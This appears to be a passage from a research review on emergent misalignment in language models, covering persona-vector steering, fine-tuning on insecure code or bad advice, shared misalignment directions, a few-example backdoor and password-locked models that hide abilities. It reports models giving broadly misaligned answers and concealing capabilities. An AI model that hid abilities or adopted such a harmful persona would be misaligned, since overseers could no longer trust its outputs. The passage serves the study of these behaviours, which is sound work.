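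Across three training seeds, the transplant made an average of 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. Higher doses produced more misalignment until the text lost coherence. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction, so the result applies only to runs that produced enough to define one. On twenty questions not used to define the direction, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% without steering.

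These effects are small, but the recipient had never trained on the harmful data, so that training can't have created its response. In the original instruct model, the same kind of direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800. Drake and Eberstadt then built a second vector in that model itself, by contrasting prompts for a bad persona with prompts for a good one. At the same length, this vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned.

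An experimenter who had tried only the first direction would have recorded a flat curve and might have concluded that the instruct model lacked the structure. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the first direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model, which don't represent misalignment in its parent. If so, only part of the direction existed before fine-tuning.

The raw base model's response suggests that the structure predates instruction tuning. Nadaf's experiment doesn't settle this because its subspace came from an instruct model. To look for the origin directly, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model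 could write coherently enough for the method to work. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end.

Vectors from those early checkpoints could still steer the finished instruct model, even though the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training adjusts how strongly a persona appears and does not create it. They did not fine-tune any model into misalignment, so their evidence does not show whether such fine-tuning uses the persona vectors that were already available.

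### The same data can recruit or build

Whether fine-tuning uses an existing direction seems to depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned on insecure code and found that 3.7 times as much of an adapter's weight change lay along the misalignment direction as chance would predict. When they trained all the weights, the figure was 1.4 times, and the model hardly became misaligned. The misalignment rate also fell as the adapter's rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

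They propose that a small adapter can't easily build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it reuses a persona that happens to help. Training with more capacity builds the narrow mechanism and leaves the persona alone. If they are right, either hypothesis can be true of the same model and data, depending on the training method.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The rank comparison used one seed, higher ranks also reached a lower training loss, and smaller Qwen models did not show the pattern. Weight changes were also not concentrated along the second vector, built from persona prompts.

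The result was different for overtly harmful data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, pushing the activations away from the misalignment direction raised the resulting rate of broad misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Random pushes of the same size did not raise it.

Their explanation is that training compensates for the push. Suppose that giving the bad advice requires a position of +0.2 along the direction and the push subtracts 0.1. Training must then adjust the weights to supply 0.3, which leaves an excess of 0.1 once the push stops. This is indirect evidence that training uses the direction. Compensation also explains why Nadaf's removal had the opposite effect, because removal resets the position to zero no matter how much the weights supply, so supplying more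 would make no difference.

### One shared direction or several?

If fine-tuning reuses an existing structure, models trained on different harmful data should end up with similar directions. Soligo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Nadaf, found that directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice had cosine similarities above 0.8 in almost every layer. Removing one model's direction from two others reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

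The similarity extends to the attention heads that contribute most to misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked each model's heads by this contribution. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice.

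But in all three sets of bad advice, someone asks for a recommendation and gets a reckless one, and training on such similar data could create similar structures from scratch. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this by including models trained on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

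Drake and Eberstadt also found limited sharing after correcting for activations varying far more along some directions than others. The correction reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Code and medicine had the highest corrected similarity of any two different datasets, at 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't account for the low similarity between datasets.

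The transfer prediction therefore holds for similar training data and largely fails across formats, so a single universal misalignment direction can't explain all these models. A set of related structures still could, if the training data determines which of them fine-tuning uses.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* goes further and rejects the idea of a general evil persona. Fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers the further a test prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Four models that were only instructed to be evil had an average correlation of −0.08, but this average is misleading because the individual values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. One of the four behaved much like its fine-tuned counterpart.

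The distances come from the original model, so they too show that something present before fine-tuning shapes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards. But predictability doesn't imply a prior disposition. A model fine-tuned to answer cookery questions in rhyme would probably rhyme more often on questions about gardening than on questions about tax law. The original activations might predict this difference well, even if the model had no tendency to rhyme before fine-tuning.

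### Why broad misalignment may be easier to learn

An existing structure could also explain why models learn to be bad in general when the data only require them to be bad at one thing. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues searched over learning-rate schedules and found no clearly narrower solution that fitted the data as well, which is compatible with that argument.

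Drake and Eberstadt measured the advantage by steering the original instruct model slightly along the misalignment direction and recording how the loss on insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, so moving towards misalignment made the insecure code easier to predict. A random direction had a slope of about zero. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep, so most of the benefit is not specific to insecure code. The direction may partly encode something that makes any code easier to predict, such as a departure from the usual chat style.

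They repeated the measurement in models whose weights they had fully retrained on four datasets:

| Training data | Size of the loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The order is the same in both columns. This is promising but needs more cases, because with only four datasets a meaningless measure would match perfectly one time in 24. The slopes also come from models that had already finished training. To forecast misalignment, an experimenter would need a slope that predicts it before then.

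### When a few examples reveal an ability

The amount of training data is also evidence. If a handful of examples brings out a complex ability, the examples can hardly have taught all of it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this idea on models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so the researchers knew the abilities were there even when ordinary prompts couldn't bring them out.

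Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which here needed only judgments of the model's own answers, often succeeded too but was less reliable. The study warns that password-locked models differ from natural cases of hidden ability. Fine-tuning created the lock, so further fine-tuning may remove it unusually easily.

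Conversely, fast learning is not reliable evidence of a hidden ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor from fewer than a hundred examples, with no earlier tendency to draw on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more data. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of task-relevant information training stores in the weights.

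By a rough calculation, choosing one of 1,000 behaviours that a model can already produce takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 options. Learning the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes up to 1,000 bits. Ten examples that each give one answer supply at most 10 bits about those answers. If the model then gets most of the other 990 questions right, it must already have had the knowledge.

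A few examples reveal an existing ability when the model improves on material that they don't contain and that no short rule could generate. A few examples can also teach a model something new if it is a short rule, such as responding in a particular language when a trigger appears. The best control is a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If it learns just as quickly from the same examples, the first model's speed is not evidence that it already had the ability.

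By this standard, emergent misalignment reveals content the model already had. Insecure code contains no arguments for enslaving humanity, so a model that produces them after fine-tuning must have learned the material earlier. But the tendency to answer as a bad character is simple enough that fine-tuning could teach it from scratch and rely on pretraining for everything the character says. The change in activations at low shares of bad data fits this account as well as it fits a hidden tendency that existed before fine-tuning.

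### Is the injected behaviour a mimic?

The main objection to injection experiments is that the added vector may imitate a disposition instead of revealing one. In the crudest version, the vector forces sinister words into the text. That doesn't fit Nadaf's results, where nearly all the answers were coherent up to a dose of 0.30. On seven of the eight standard questions, the injected model was more misaligned at that dose than the fine-tuned one.

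A better version of the objection is that the answers, though coherent, may have little bearing on ordinary use. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the standard questions. The injection curve allows a rough estimate of how rare such answers might be. Between doses of 0.20 and 0.30, the log-odds rose by about 26 per unit of dose, and extending that line back to zero gives a rate of 0.03%. The line predicts 1.6% at a dose of 0.15, five times the observed rate, so the true unsteered rate is probably lower still. On this evidence, the model responded strongly to the persona direction and had almost no tendency to misbehave without it.

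This would matter less if ordinary prompts could move the activations as far as the injection does. In a preliminary check, Nadaf found that the median projection of test prompts was at least 5% of the typical activation size for at least one direction at one layer. Misalignment became noticeable at an added dose of 20%. The two figures are hard to compare because the projection may be a constant that all prompts share, and the check ignored the projection's sign.

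Natural variation along a misalignment direction doesn't always affect answers the way steering would suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* added random tokens to the ends of the standard questions and measured how the activations and answers of fine-tuned models changed. In Qwen3.5-27B, answers were more evil when the activations lay further along the misalignment direction (a correlation of 0.69), but in Gemma-3-27B there was almost no relationship (−0.06). A direction fitted to predict evil answers from the original model's activations had higher correlations, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.55 for Gemma. The direction that separates good answers from bad ones may therefore differ from the one along which small changes in a prompt alter behaviour.

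A direct test would be to find realistic prompts that move the model 0.20 along the persona direction without injection, then count its misaligned answers. A rate near the 5.6% that injection produced at that dose would suggest that the model also behaves this way in situations it could realistically encounter. If the model reached the same position and still answered well, the injection would be causing a response that ordinary use doesn't trigger. The prompts would have to avoid asking the model to play a bad character, because misaligned answers would then show only that it follows instructions.
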